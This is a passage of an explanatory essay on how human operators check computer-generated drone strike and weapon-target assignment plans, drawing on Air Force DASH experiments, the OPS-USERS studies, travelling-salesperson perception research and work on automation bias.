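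For the first version of Plan 2, a validator would start D3 with 25 minutes of battery. D3 would have 9 minutes left at minute 16 and none at minute 25. It must still be flying to strike at minute 27, so the validator would reject the plan and report the drone, the time and the broken condition. The operator gets a specific fault to correct and doesn't have to trust the planner to produce feasible plans.

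A validator could run all the checks in the table on 6,000 plans of 20 drones each in well under a minute, since they come to about 60 million simple comparisons. It doesn't search for plans, so it is much shorter than a planner and engineers can test it more thoroughly. It is most useful when the planner isn't guaranteed to follow the rules, as with a language model, which can easily write a plan that breaks them. A correct exact solver never returns a plan that breaks its constraints.

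In the second version of Plan 2, D1 and D3 meet at minute 19. The validator rejects the plan if the engineers' rules include a minimum distance between drones. Without that rule, it accepts the plan and the two drones collide. "Feasible" on the operator's screen therefore means that the plan breaks none of the rules in the file.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Claude's main example of a fault from DASH-2, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather was cloudy. Such a weapon can be in range, suit the target and appear only once in the plan, so it would pass every check that ignores the weather.

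Once someone has noticed the problem, checking for it takes one look-up per weapon. But that person has to record which weapons have infrared sensors, write the rule that they need a clear view, and connect the program to weather data. Claude blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. He also called them subtle, and Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than absurd ones.

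A rule can also be incomplete. The range check for D1 compares 22 minutes of flight with 25 minutes of battery, which is correct in still air. A 10 km/h headwind cuts the drone's ground speed from 60 to 50 km/h, so the flight takes 26.4 minutes and D1 falls short of target B. A validator that ignores wind reports no violation. Wrong data can also hide a violation, even when every rule is complete, but that is a separate fault with different remedies.

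The company with 70 per cent valid recommendations could have cut its invalid share from about 30 per cent to below 10 per cent with one fix, so a single omission or mistake caused at least two thirds of the failures. Flaws this common are easy to find by sampling. If a fault affects one plan in five, an operator who examines 10 plans at random has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it. After engineers fix it, a validator can apply the new rule to every later plan. A fault that affects one plan in a thousand would probably not show up in a two-week experiment.

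The sampling works only if the operator recognises the fault. During DASH-2, developers often sat next to the battle managers and changed their software based on what they heard. This is a sensible way to turn an operator's knowledge into written rules, but it depends on how much the operator knows. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of the other services' systems. An operator in his position might spot a bad choice of fighter aircraft but miss an equally bad choice of satellite.

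Having the program check the written rules and the operator check everything else is a good division of labour as long as the operator knows which rules the program has covered. If the screen shows only "feasible", the operator may assume that the program has checked the weather when it hasn't, and then nobody will have checked it. If the screen also listed the checks that the program ran and the conditions it didn't consider, the operator would know what was left to check.

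### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent figure

The third experiment, in September 2025, involved larger plans that the Air Force calls battle courses of action. According to a solicitation on BidNet Direct, the software starts from a weapon already matched with its target, works out which supporting actions the strike needs, and arranges them so that every participant ends up somewhere acceptable. These plans therefore need many of the checks that cover several vehicles at once, such as the timing of refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance.

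Seven teams built software for operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Ohlund's results appear in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which the Air Force published in January 2026. The software produced plans in less than a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time, routes and the grouping of forces. Human plans typically took about 19 minutes. The results rated 97 per cent of the best system's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

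The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither that report nor Henley's article names the judges, defines "viable" or gives the number of plans judged. They don't mention whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or whether several judges scored the same plan and agreed. If the judges compared the plans with a written list of rules, the 97 per cent measures how well the software followed that list. If experienced officers judged them freely, it would also cover some unwritten rules and would be much better evidence. The published accounts don't specify which method the judges used.

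The comparison also favours the software. The 97 per cent is for the best of several systems, and Henley gives no figures for the others, while the 48 per cent describes the human plans in general. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, put them under pressure and given them an hour. The operators worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data and had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including spreadsheets with each weapon's probability of defeating a target. They often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best system had reformatted all of this material so that its software could use it.

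Even so, the result supports giving the written checks to programs, because a tired person is more likely than a computer to make a mistake when looking up a weapon's range in a spreadsheet. The 48 per cent figure also suggests that these operators would have found it hard to review such plans from memory, although reviewing a plan is easier than writing one.

DASH-3 provides less evidence about the fault that Claude described two months after DASH-2. Because of limits in the simulation, people introduced weather by announcing events such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus of the experiment. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* quotes his colleague Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, as saying that weather must be incorporated correctly and is perhaps hard to code for. A system could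 score 97 per cent under these conditions and still choose an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy.

Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. If she meant that these plans needed more work before use, it is unclear whether the judges would have counted them as viable. If 97 per cent of plans are viable and errors are independent, a set of 20 plans has about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one that isn't viable.

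### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). It connected three kinds of software in sequence. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built the full plan. Each simulation used tools from different companies, so a mistake in one tool could become an input to the next.

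Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators served as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's reasoning and reported its limits to the developers. Henley identifies who assessed the plans more clearly than the Air Force did for DASH-3, but the evaluators were also the software's users, and Henley doesn't report what share of the plans were viable. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the tool, which is about 10 minutes each. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was still under way.

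Another DASH followed in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each trial as it happened and showed the results to operators and companies. The article gives no figures for speed or viability, but it reports that the rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may attack, changed while the simulation was running.

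A change like this can make a plan infeasible between the check and the strike. A validator can repeat its checks in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has entered the new rule in a form the program can use. The plan also changes if drones take over each other's targets after a loss, as Auterion's software allows. The operator will then have checked pairings that no longer exist, and the drones have to run the checks themselves, using the rules they had at launch.

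## Checking how a plan covers the commander's priorities

A plan can satisfy every hard constraint and still neglect the targets the commander cares about most. An operator can see this by reading the list when there are four drones, but needs a summary when there are 40 drones and 30 targets. The obvious one is *priority coverage*, the share of targets or tasks at each priority level (high, medium and low) that the plan deals with.

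Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Aurora Flight Sciences built such a summary into OPS-USERS, a system that lets one person supervise several unmanned aircraft and boats. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes how it works and what happened when people used it.

### A plan drawn as a shape

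In an OPS-USERS mission, the vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. The operator labels each target hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The software turns this into a list of tasks, such as searching a bay or revisiting a target, and assigns each one a vehicle and a time.

The operator reviews the result in a schedule comparison tool, which draws three schedules as shapes. Grey is the schedule the vehicles are following, green is the planner's latest proposal, and blue is a working copy the operator can change. A grid in the upper half of each shape fills in to show the area the vehicles would search. Below it, a "ladder" with three levels shows the percentages of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule assigns. The designers' rule is that the shape with the most colour is the best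 plan, so the operator can compare schedules at a glance.

The operator can also ask what would happen if the vehicles took on another task. When the operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle marked "assign", the planner computes a new schedule and the blue shape changes to match. If the planner can't fit the task in because of time, fuel or more important tasks, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts the proposed or the working schedule, or keeps the current one.

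A task that pops out of the triangle may still be possible. OPS-USERS assigns tasks with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. In the earlier example, the algorithm's auction left out target Y although the two drones could have covered both X and Y. An operator who dragged Y into the triangle would see it pop out.

When the planner finds a schedule with a predicted score at least 10 per cent higher than the current one, a button turns green and flashes. Clare, Cummings and colleagues explain in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that the score rises with the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and falls with the time vehicles take to reach them. The ladders therefore show most of what the planner optimises. However, the shape leaves out travel time, and its upper half shows the searched area, which isn't part of the score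 as Clare and colleagues describe it. A green shape could have less colour than the grey one and still represent the schedule with the higher score.

"Most colour" is also ambiguous when one schedule assigns more high-priority tasks and another searches more area. Which schedule shows more colour then depends on how large the designers drew each part of the shape.

### Approving tasks without seeing who does them

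The operator of OPS-USERS approves a list of tasks but isn't shown which vehicle will do each one. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, call this list the strategic-level plan. After approval, the vehicles bid for the tasks and can later swap them without further approval.

Cummings and colleagues defend leaving out the pairings, arguing that one person can't direct several vehicles individually and that the omission saves the operator's attention for decisions that need human knowledge. This is reasonable for searching, where it often matters little which aircraft flies over a field as long as one does.

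Pairing matters much more for weapons, as the four-drone example showed. OPS-USERS mostly avoids the problem because only one of its vehicles is armed, so there is no weapon to choose. The operator must also confirm that a target is hostile and approve each launch separately. With a fleet of armed drones that had different kill probabilities, the right weapon for each target would not be obvious, and the operator probably would not have time to consider every launch.

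Some people who used OPS-USERS disliked how little it showed them. One participant in the study by Clare and colleagues wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making". Another couldn't understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. There may have been a good reason, such as too little fuel, but the shapes don't show it.

### What happened when people reviewed the plans

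Cummings and colleagues had 31 participants each supervise four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. After about 30 minutes of training, each participant ran three ten-minute missions. The planner could find a supposedly better schedule about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held most of these back and prompted participants to review a new one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission.

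Most participants largely ignored the prompts or followed them only part of the time. A cluster analysis identified nine who reviewed schedules at the set intervals. These nine changed about 30 per cent of the proposed schedules and accepted the rest.

To find out what the software would have achieved without this help, the experimenters then had one operator run 27 missions, nine at each rate to match the nine reviewers. This operator opened the comparison tool at every prompt, accepted every proposed schedule and never created a search task.

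The nine reviewers searched up to 30 per cent more area than the obedient operator and found up to 50 per cent more targets, probably because they could make up for the planner's short horizon. The computation needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so the vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead and could miss a promising area further away. A person looking at the map could see such an area and create a task to search it.

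The reviewers did no better than the software at tasks that depended on quick calculation. The software tracked found targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time, and the reviewers didn't measurably improve on that. They also destroyed no more hostile targets. Once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it until the order to fire arrived, which left little for the reviewers to improve.

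The largest gains, including the 30 per cent figure, came partly from prompting every 30 seconds, which handicapped the planner. Vehicles searched in their spare time, and the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when prompts came less often. When prompts came every 120 seconds, the reviewers no longer had a significant lead in area searched, though they still found over 20 per cent more targets.

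### How much the experiment proves

The nine reviewers are a poor guide to what operators in general would do. Cummings and colleagues analysed this group alone because its members had performed better than the other 22. They might have done well whatever method they used, which limits what a comparison between them and the software can show.

The comparison with the obedient operator leaves out the other 22, who matter to whether human review helps. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and got less out of the vehicles. If those operators also did worse than the obedient one, the average person in the experiment may have added much less than 50 per cent, or even done harm. A better test would randomly assign people either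 to review schedules or to accept them all, and would count everyone in both groups.

Relying on a single obedient operator is a smaller problem. The operator had almost no scheduling decisions to make and usually responded in under half a second, so ten such people would probably have produced similar results. But the operator still had to identify targets and approve launches, and one person's skill at that affects all 27 missions.

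The bigger difficulty in drawing conclusions about plan approval is that the reviewers, unlike the obedient operator, changed schedules in the comparison tool and could also add their own search tasks on the map. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Much of the gain may have come from the search tasks, which require a sense of where targets might be hiding but no ability to tell a good schedule from a bad one. The paper also doesn't report whether the 30 per cent of schedules that people changed were worse than the ones they accepted.

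The experiment is decent evidence that a willing person can improve a search by supplying knowledge the planner lacks. It is weak evidence that a person can detect a poor plan by looking at the shapes. It provides no evidence about choosing among weapons, because it included only one.

### Letting operators choose what counts

A summary of priorities is useful only if the planner's definition of each priority matches the operator's. Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that the planner had frustrated about 35 per cent of participants in the earlier experiment. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Participants could ask for extra tasks but couldn't change how the planner scored a schedule.

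Clare and colleagues tried to fix this. Their 30 participants each used one of three versions of OPS-USERS. One version kept the fixed score. Another let the operator select a single goal from five: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third let the operator select any combination of these goals, which the planner weighted equally.

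Overall mission performance was about the same in all three versions. Operators who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately and were more confident. Those limited to one goal changed it an average of 28 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12 times for those who could combine them. Three operators limited to one goal destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody using the other versions did. Clare and colleagues couldn't tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design was to blame, and three people are too few to settle it. But the operators could not have seen from the ladders that the attack was forbidden, because a ladder counts a task as covered whether or not the operator currently has permission to carry it out.

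### Full coverage, poor plan

A ladder like the one in OPS-USERS shows each task as either assigned or not. That works well enough for revisiting a target, but a drone sent to destroy a target may fail, and the ladder looks the same whether the drone's chance of success is 90 per cent or 10 per cent.

In the four-drone example, let A be the high-priority target, B the medium and C the low. Plan 1 and Plan 2 both send at least one drone to every target, so the tool would show all three levels of the ladder as full for both, although one plan scores 140 and the other 162. It would draw the same full ladder for the worst plan that attacks all three targets, which scores 65.6. The operator also can't ask a useful "what if" question about Plan 1, because the triangle accepts unassigned tasks and Plan 1 has none. D1 and D3 should swap targets, but the display leaves out the vehicles, so the operator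 can't try the swap.

A plan with a fuller ladder can even score lower. Suppose D2, D3 and D4 all attack A, D1 attacks B, and nobody attacks C. The chance of destroying A is 94 per cent, worth 94 points, and B contributes 48 as in Plan 2. The total is 142, two points more than Plan 1, although the bottom level of the ladder is empty.

| Summary | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan that skips C |
|---|---|---|---|
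| Share of high / medium / low targets attacked | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 0% |
| Chance of destroying A / B / C | 98% / 30% / 60% | 90% / 80% / 60% | 94% / 80% / 0% |
| Expected number of targets destroyed | 1.88 | 2.30 | 1.74 |
| Expected value destroyed, out of 200 | 140 | 162 | 142 |

A display that showed only the chance of destroying the top target would be worse than the ladder because it would make the wrong plan look better. Plan 1 has a 98 per cent chance of destroying A and Plan 2 has a 90 per cent chance, and an operator with a few seconds to decide will look at the top target first.

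Omissions are harder to see in larger plans. If a plan covers 95 per cent of 20 high-priority targets, the percentage doesn't show whether the uncovered target is a minor depot or the radar that would detect all the other drones. OPS-USERS lists the unassigned tasks, and any coverage display should do the same.

The ladders also mix different kinds of task. A schedule that gives up tracking one high-priority target to destroy another leaves the top level unchanged. This trade occurred in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, where more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. An operator who cares about both tracking and destroying targets needs a separate figure for each.

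### Figures that would expose Plan 1

The simplest improvement is to show the chance of destroying each target instead of the share of targets attacked. In the table, the chance for B is 30 per cent under Plan 1 and 80 per cent under Plan 2, while the chance for C is the same in both. The operator can see that Plan 1 raises the chance of destroying A by 8 percentage points but lowers the chance of destroying B by 50. These percentages don't depend on the target values, which may not match the commander's own, so an operator who knows that destroying A matters far more than anything else can prefer Plan 1.

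With more than a few targets, the display has to average the chances within each priority level, and an average can also mislead. If ten high-priority targets average 80 per cent, each may have an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed, or eight may be certain to be destroyed while nobody attacks the other two. Showing the lowest chance in each level next to the average distinguishes these cases.

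The rule about colour can also be made exact by drawing each target as a block whose size is proportional to its target value, and filling it to the chance that the plan destroys it. For Plan 1, A's block has size 100 and is 98 per cent full, B's has size 60 and is 30 per cent full, and C's has size 40 and is 60 per cent full. The coloured area is 98 + 18 + 24 = 140, which is the plan's score. The plan with the most colour would then always have the highest expected value destroyed, provided the planner's values and kill probabilities are right.

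People also judge plans by things other than how well they cover the priorities. Clare describes an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six participants planned missions for several drones and were told to maximise target value and minimise time. By those two measures, participants produced the best plans when they couldn't adjust the weights in the planner's score. They said afterwards that they had also considered factors such as risk, and had decided for themselves how much risk to accept. Six people are very few, but the explanation is plausible. A coverage display should therefore show expected losses and mission duration separately, so that operators don't have to guess them from a map.

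All of these figures are most useful when the operator has two plans to compare. If the operator sees only Plan 1, its 98, 30 and 60 per cent look like sensible priorities because the most valuable target gets the most attention. To find the fault without a second plan, the operator needs to see how much each drone adds to the score and how much it would add on another target. D1 adds only 18 points on A but would add 33.6 on B, even with D3 already there. No other drone in Plan 1, and no drone in Plan 2, would add more on a different target.

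A program can test every move of a single drone to another target with eight short calculations for four drones and three targets, or 180 for 20 drones and 10 targets. The display could then highlight only D1. The check misses improvements that require two drones to change targets at once. It also requires the display to show which vehicle goes where, which OPS-USERS omits to save the operator's attention.

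## Judging by eye whether a better plan exists

Without a program that tries out swaps, the operator can only judge by eye whether a plan seems good enough. The closest evidence on how well people do this comes from the *travelling salesperson problem*, in which the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start.

The travelling salesman problem is hard for the same reasons as target assignment, and 20 points already allow about 6 × 10^16 tours. The main difference is that the quality of a tour depends only on distance, which people can see, so tours are easier to judge by eye than assignment plans.

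### Drawing a short tour

People are good at drawing short tours by hand. *Global perceptual processing in problem solving* (Ormerod and Chronicle, 1999) describes an earlier experiment with 10 and 20 points in which the best hand-drawn tours were less than 0.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Always going to the nearest unvisited point produced tours averaging 7.3 per cent longer than the shortest, and two better heuristics came within about 2 per cent. *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem* (Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues) cites work in which people's tours were within 11 per cent of the shortest with as many as 120 points.

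*Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022) reports that the time people need to find a tour grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. The time would grow much faster if they compared alternatives, so people seem to see a good tour in the pattern of points without calculating it. One might expect them to also recognise a good tour that somebody else has drawn.

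### Recognising the shortest tour

Ormerod and Chronicle tested this with six sets of 10 points. For each set they drew the shortest tour and others roughly 15, 25, 35 and 45 per cent longer. In the first experiment, 24 students rated each tour from 1 to 5 on how good it looked as a figure. The shorter the tour, the better the average rating.

In the other three experiments, participants were asked directly whether the tour on the screen was the shortest possible. In the last, 22 students had two seconds for each answer. They were nearly always right about the shortest tours and about those 45 per cent longer than the shortest. For tours 15 per cent longer, they did no better than chance.

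An operator with this pattern of accuracy would approve many poor plans. Suppose half of the tours the operator reviews are the shortest possible and half are 15 per cent too long. The operator accepts nearly all of the first half and about half of the second, so about a third of the approved tours are too long. Plan 1 in the four-drone example falls 14 per cent short of the best score. Tour lengths and expected values are on different scales, but people were guessing when tours were too long by about that percentage.

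The high accuracy on the shortest tours doesn't show that anyone could tell the best tour from one 2.6 per cent longer. In the second experiment, half of the tours counted as the shortest were actually 2.6 per cent longer on average, and the experimenters scored "yes" as correct for those too. The point sets were also easy. Five of the six started as dots on a circle, with one to five of them moved inside, so the shortest tour looked something like a ring.

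Fourteen people who could look for as long as they liked showed much the same pattern of errors as another group who had only two seconds. Ormerod and Chronicle think that people quickly perceive an overall shape in the points and check the tour against it. To test this, they showed the points alone before the tour appeared. A preview of a tenth of a second made the answers faster, but a preview of two seconds didn't, although it gave people more time to work out the tour point by point. The results weren't entirely consistent, because a quarter of a second helped less than either a tenth or a half, which they tentatively attribute to eye movements. If they are right about the shape, an operator who only looks at a plan for longer won't judge it much better.

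Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures*, used harder material. They showed people 162 tours of 25 irregularly placed points and asked how attractive each one was. None of the tours crossed itself, and they were between 0 and 25 per cent longer than the best tour a computer had found. In a draft of the paper, the average rating depended mostly on how close the tour was to the best. The published version puts more weight on how much the participants disagreed. Some preferred figures that enclosed an area within a short boundary, while others preferred a long boundary and so found worse tours more attractive. An average over many people can therefore track quality even when a particular person prefers worse tours, which matters because usually only one person approves a plan.

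The participants also judged beauty and not length, so the study shows only that the two are related.

### Choosing between finished tours

Comparing plans ought to be easier than judging one alone. In *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, MacGregor (2017) showed 20 volunteers pairs of tours through the same points and gave them 10 seconds to say which was shorter. He rotated one tour in each pair to hide that the points were the same. He made the lengths differ by less than 2 per cent, too little for people to see, to find out what people go by when length itself doesn't help.

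People judged the length of a tour by whether it crossed itself. When only one of two tours did, they judged it to be the longer one 66 per cent of the time. In a second experiment the figure was 67 per cent for a single crossing and 71 per cent for several. Crossings beyond the first made no difference. MacGregor had deliberately chosen crossed tours that were slightly shorter, so in these pairs people picked the wrong tour about two times out of three.

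Kyritsis and colleagues gave 120 people a more realistic choice. In each trial, participants saw four tours through the same 30 to 70 points, produced by four common heuristics, and had to click on the shortest. They were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The number of points made little or no difference.

People did not use all the information in the picture. Kyritsis and colleagues built a statistical model that used only the area each tour enclosed, the number of crossings and how much the lengths of the legs varied. When the model classed a tour as the shortest, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Its task was somewhat easier than the participants', because nearly half of the tours in its test were the shortest, compared with one in four on their screens. But the gap between its accuracy and theirs is large enough to suggest that a program would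 judge a picture better than a person, even if it couldn't measure the distances.

Kyritsis and colleagues contrast their 47 per cent with success rates of 66 to 91 per cent that they attribute to MacGregor, but they misread those figures. MacGregor's participants correctly judged which tour enclosed the smaller *area* 91 per cent of the time, and they followed the crossing cue to the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time.

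Across the experiments, the smallest difference people could see by eye in a tour shown alone was somewhere between 15 and 45 per cent. They could not see differences below 2 per cent even with the tours side by side. That matters little for a strike plan, because its numbers are rarely accurate to 2 per cent, but missing a difference of 15 per cent matters much more.

### Crossings, area and other misleading cues

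A tour that crosses itself can always be shortened. The two crossing legs are the diagonals of a four-sided figure, and either pair of opposite sides is shorter in total than the diagonals. Replacing the crossing legs with the pair that keeps the tour a single loop therefore shortens it. MacGregor's participants also treated a crossing as a sign that a different tour without crossings was shorter, which doesn't follow.

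On a map of an assignment plan, the same cue can be harmful. In Plan 2, the routes of D1 and D3 cross, and an operator might swap their targets to remove the crossing. If the routes cross at a right angle, the swap would shorten their combined flight from 38 km to about 29 km. This would save fuel, but it would also turn Plan 2 into Plan 1.

Area is a less consistent cue. MacGregor's participants judged the tour with the smaller area to be shorter in 62 and 66 per cent of pairs in two experiments, although the lengths were practically equal. But Kyritsis and colleagues' participants tended to choose the tour with the larger area. One possible reason is that Kyritsis and colleagues did not count the area inside loops formed where a tour crosses itself, so a preference for larger area partly reflected a dislike of crossings. Larger areas also went with shorter tours in their material. People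 may use area in whichever way suits the pictures in front of them, which would make it hard to predict how they would use it on a new kind of display.

People don't always know which cues they are using. Three quarters of the participants in MacGregor's first experiment mentioned crossings when he asked them, but only 30 per cent mentioned area or a similar property, although both cues had about the same effect.

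### Costs that the map doesn't show

Finding a short tour is an unusually visual problem, and even small changes make it less so. Ormerod and Chronicle mention a student's unpublished pilot study in which participants drew tours over an outline map of the United States. The outline was irrelevant to the task and far less detailed than a military map, yet it made their tours about as bad as those the nearest-point rule produces.

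In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (2026), a conference talk, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues went further by changing how a tour's length was calculated. Participants drew tours through 50 cities, some of which had one of two colours. Moving from one colour to the other counted as twice the distance, so connecting two cities that were close together on the screen could still add a lot to the total. Errors ranged from 3 to 32 per cent, varying much more than on ordinary tours.

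Several participants simplified the problem by visiting all the cities of one colour and then all those of the other, which took only two switches. Others switched whenever the saving in distance seemed worth it, and one person averaged 22 switches per tour. The participants were making tours, not judging them, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well people review tours. But those who kept to two switches would probably be suspicious of a tour with six, even if it were shorter.

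A map of a weapon-target assignment problem shows neither target values nor kill probabilities, so it leaves out much more than a switching cost. If people judge tours by perceiving a shape in the points, they have no such shape to use when judging an assignment plan.

Ormerod and Chronicle suggested handling a tour's hidden costs by drawing them as distances. People could then draw one tour on the ordinary map and another on a map of costs, and a computer could combine them. Baradaran and colleagues did something similar in a computer model of their participants. The model placed the cities in three dimensions so that the distances included the switching cost, and it then behaved much like the people who kept to two switches.

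The idea works less well for weapons. The distance between two points doesn't depend on any other point, but D1's contribution on target A drops from 90 points to 18 if D2 attacks too. A drawing can't place D1 both near A and far from it. The idea would work if each target received only one drone, but in that case a computer can find the best plan almost instantly.

### Planning an attack by hand

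In *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (2009), Carretta, Warfield and Patzek tested people on a task much closer to target assignment. Twelve men who worked at an American air force base directed 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions, which are small flying weapons that search an area for targets and can coordinate with each other. In one condition, the men matched the weapons to the targets and sent each one off themselves. In the other, an automated controller coordinated the attack.

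With 16 munitions, people working by hand hit an average of 12.5 high-priority targets, and those using the controller hit 12.3. A summary of coverage would have made the two attacks look equally good.

The difference was in the timing. Participants were supposed to strike all the targets at nearly the same moment, so that the enemy had little time to react after the first hit. Arrival times in the manual attacks were 3 to 12 times as spread out, depending on the number of munitions. People also took 50 to 75 per cent longer to plan. They could not add waypoints or timing points by hand, which several of them asked for, so part of the gap comes from the tool rather than human judgement.

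The participants' ratings of their own performance are more useful for the question of approval. After each trial, they rated their confidence in their decisions about targets. The average was 4.75 out of 5 over all conditions and still 4.33 for the hardest one, manual control of 16 munitions. After the whole test, they rated their ability to carry out a simultaneous attack. For 16 munitions under manual control, that rating was only 1.5.

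Participants who felt sure of their choices still rated their timing as poor when asked about it. This suggests that an approval screen should ask about particular properties of a plan, such as whether the drones arrive together, as well as whether the operator is confident in it. However, the participants rated their timing after watching their attacks, whereas an operator has to judge it before any drone has flown. With 12 people, the study was also too small to settle whether confidence differed between the two modes.

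The study measured how well people make plans. It provides little evidence about whether they can choose the right weapon, because the paper doesn't describe any munition as better than another against a given target.

### Rules of thumb in the four-drone example

When a problem is too large to work through, people use simple rules, like avoiding crossings or keeping colours together. An operator reviewing a strike plan would probably do the same. The table shows what an operator following some reasonable rules would choose in the four-drone example.

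| Rule | Plan it leads to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Send each drone where it would destroy the most value on its own | All four on A | 99.4 |
| Send each drone to the target it is most likely to destroy | D1 and D2 on A, D3 and D4 on C | 130 |
| Send the strongest drone to the most valuable target, then keep adding the largest gain | Plan 1 | 140 |
| Swap targets so that the routes of D1 and D3 don't cross | Plan 1 | 140 |
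| None (the optimal plan) | Plan 2 | 162 |

Each rule is easy to defend in a sentence. The first one fails because it ignores the other drones, and the second because it ignores the target values. (D3 is as likely to destroy A as C, and if it goes to A the score is 123.)

The third rule is the most troublesome because it is the greedy rule that a fast planner may use, so an operator who uses the same rule will find nothing wrong with Plan 1. An operator with a different bad rule might at least object to Plan 1, but would then replace it with a worse plan.

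The same problem arises without weapons or maps, as in the *knapsack problem*, where someone chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose an aircraft can lift 10 kg, and the available items weigh 6, 5, 5 and 4 kg and are worth 60, 48, 48 and 30. A sensible rule is to keep taking the item worth the most per kilogram that still fits, which selects the 6 kg and 4 kg items, worth 90 together. The two 5 kg items are worth 96. Both loads weigh exactly 10 kg, so a picture of them wouldn't show which is better, and the only way to find out is to add up the values.

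### Improving a plan that a computer proposes

People sometimes find a better plan than a computer does. Ameri and colleagues asked 16 people to plan missions for underwater vehicles carrying different sensors. Each task needed a particular sensor, and the aim was to finish the mission as early as possible. The largest missions had 32 tasks and four vehicles, with a limit of 10 minutes. The computer used a *genetic algorithm*, a heuristic that keeps a collection of plans, changes some of them at random and retains the better ones.

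When people had to plan from scratch, the algorithm produced better plans. In the largest mission, all of its plans beat every human plan. But in three other tests, participants had to improve an existing plan, which is close to what an operator does. In the medium-sized test, with 21 tasks and three vehicles, people and the algorithm did not differ significantly, and some people did better than the algorithm. Some also beat it in the largest test, although the algorithm was better overall. The algorithm tended to end up with the same plan every time, apparently because no small change improved it. In both of these tests, when Ameri and colleagues started the algorithm from the human plans, it found better plans than either people or the algorithm had found alone.

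This is the best evidence that a person can contribute something to a plan that a heuristic produced, but the conditions were favorable. The vehicles all moved at the same speed and the tasks took no time, so the quality of a plan depended on travel distances that people could see on the map. Participants knew they were supposed to improve the plan and had minutes to do it.

They could also press a button that showed, as a percentage, how far their plan was from the best one the algorithm had found in two hours of computing, so they could find out whether a better plan existed without judging by eye. Ameri and colleagues point out that a real command system wouldn't have this figure, because there would be no earlier solution to compare with.

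## Whether operators notice a bad recommendation

The participants who judged tours by eye expected some of them to be poor, since their task was to spot the poor ones. An operator reviewing a strike plan has less reason to expect a bad one, because the software that produces the plans is usually right.

Psychologists distinguish two ways people fail to correct such software. *Automation bias* means following wrong advice, as when an operator approves a poor pairing because the planner proposed it. *Complacency* means missing a problem because the software gave no advice about it, as when an operator, seeing no warning, lets a strike go ahead after the orders have changed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, looking at what happens when software first fails after working correctly many times.

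The most detailed experiments date from 1994 and 2005 and used much cruder software than today's planners, but they are still useful as evidence about people.

### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute an airliner around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They were split into three groups of ten, each using a different version of a planning program.

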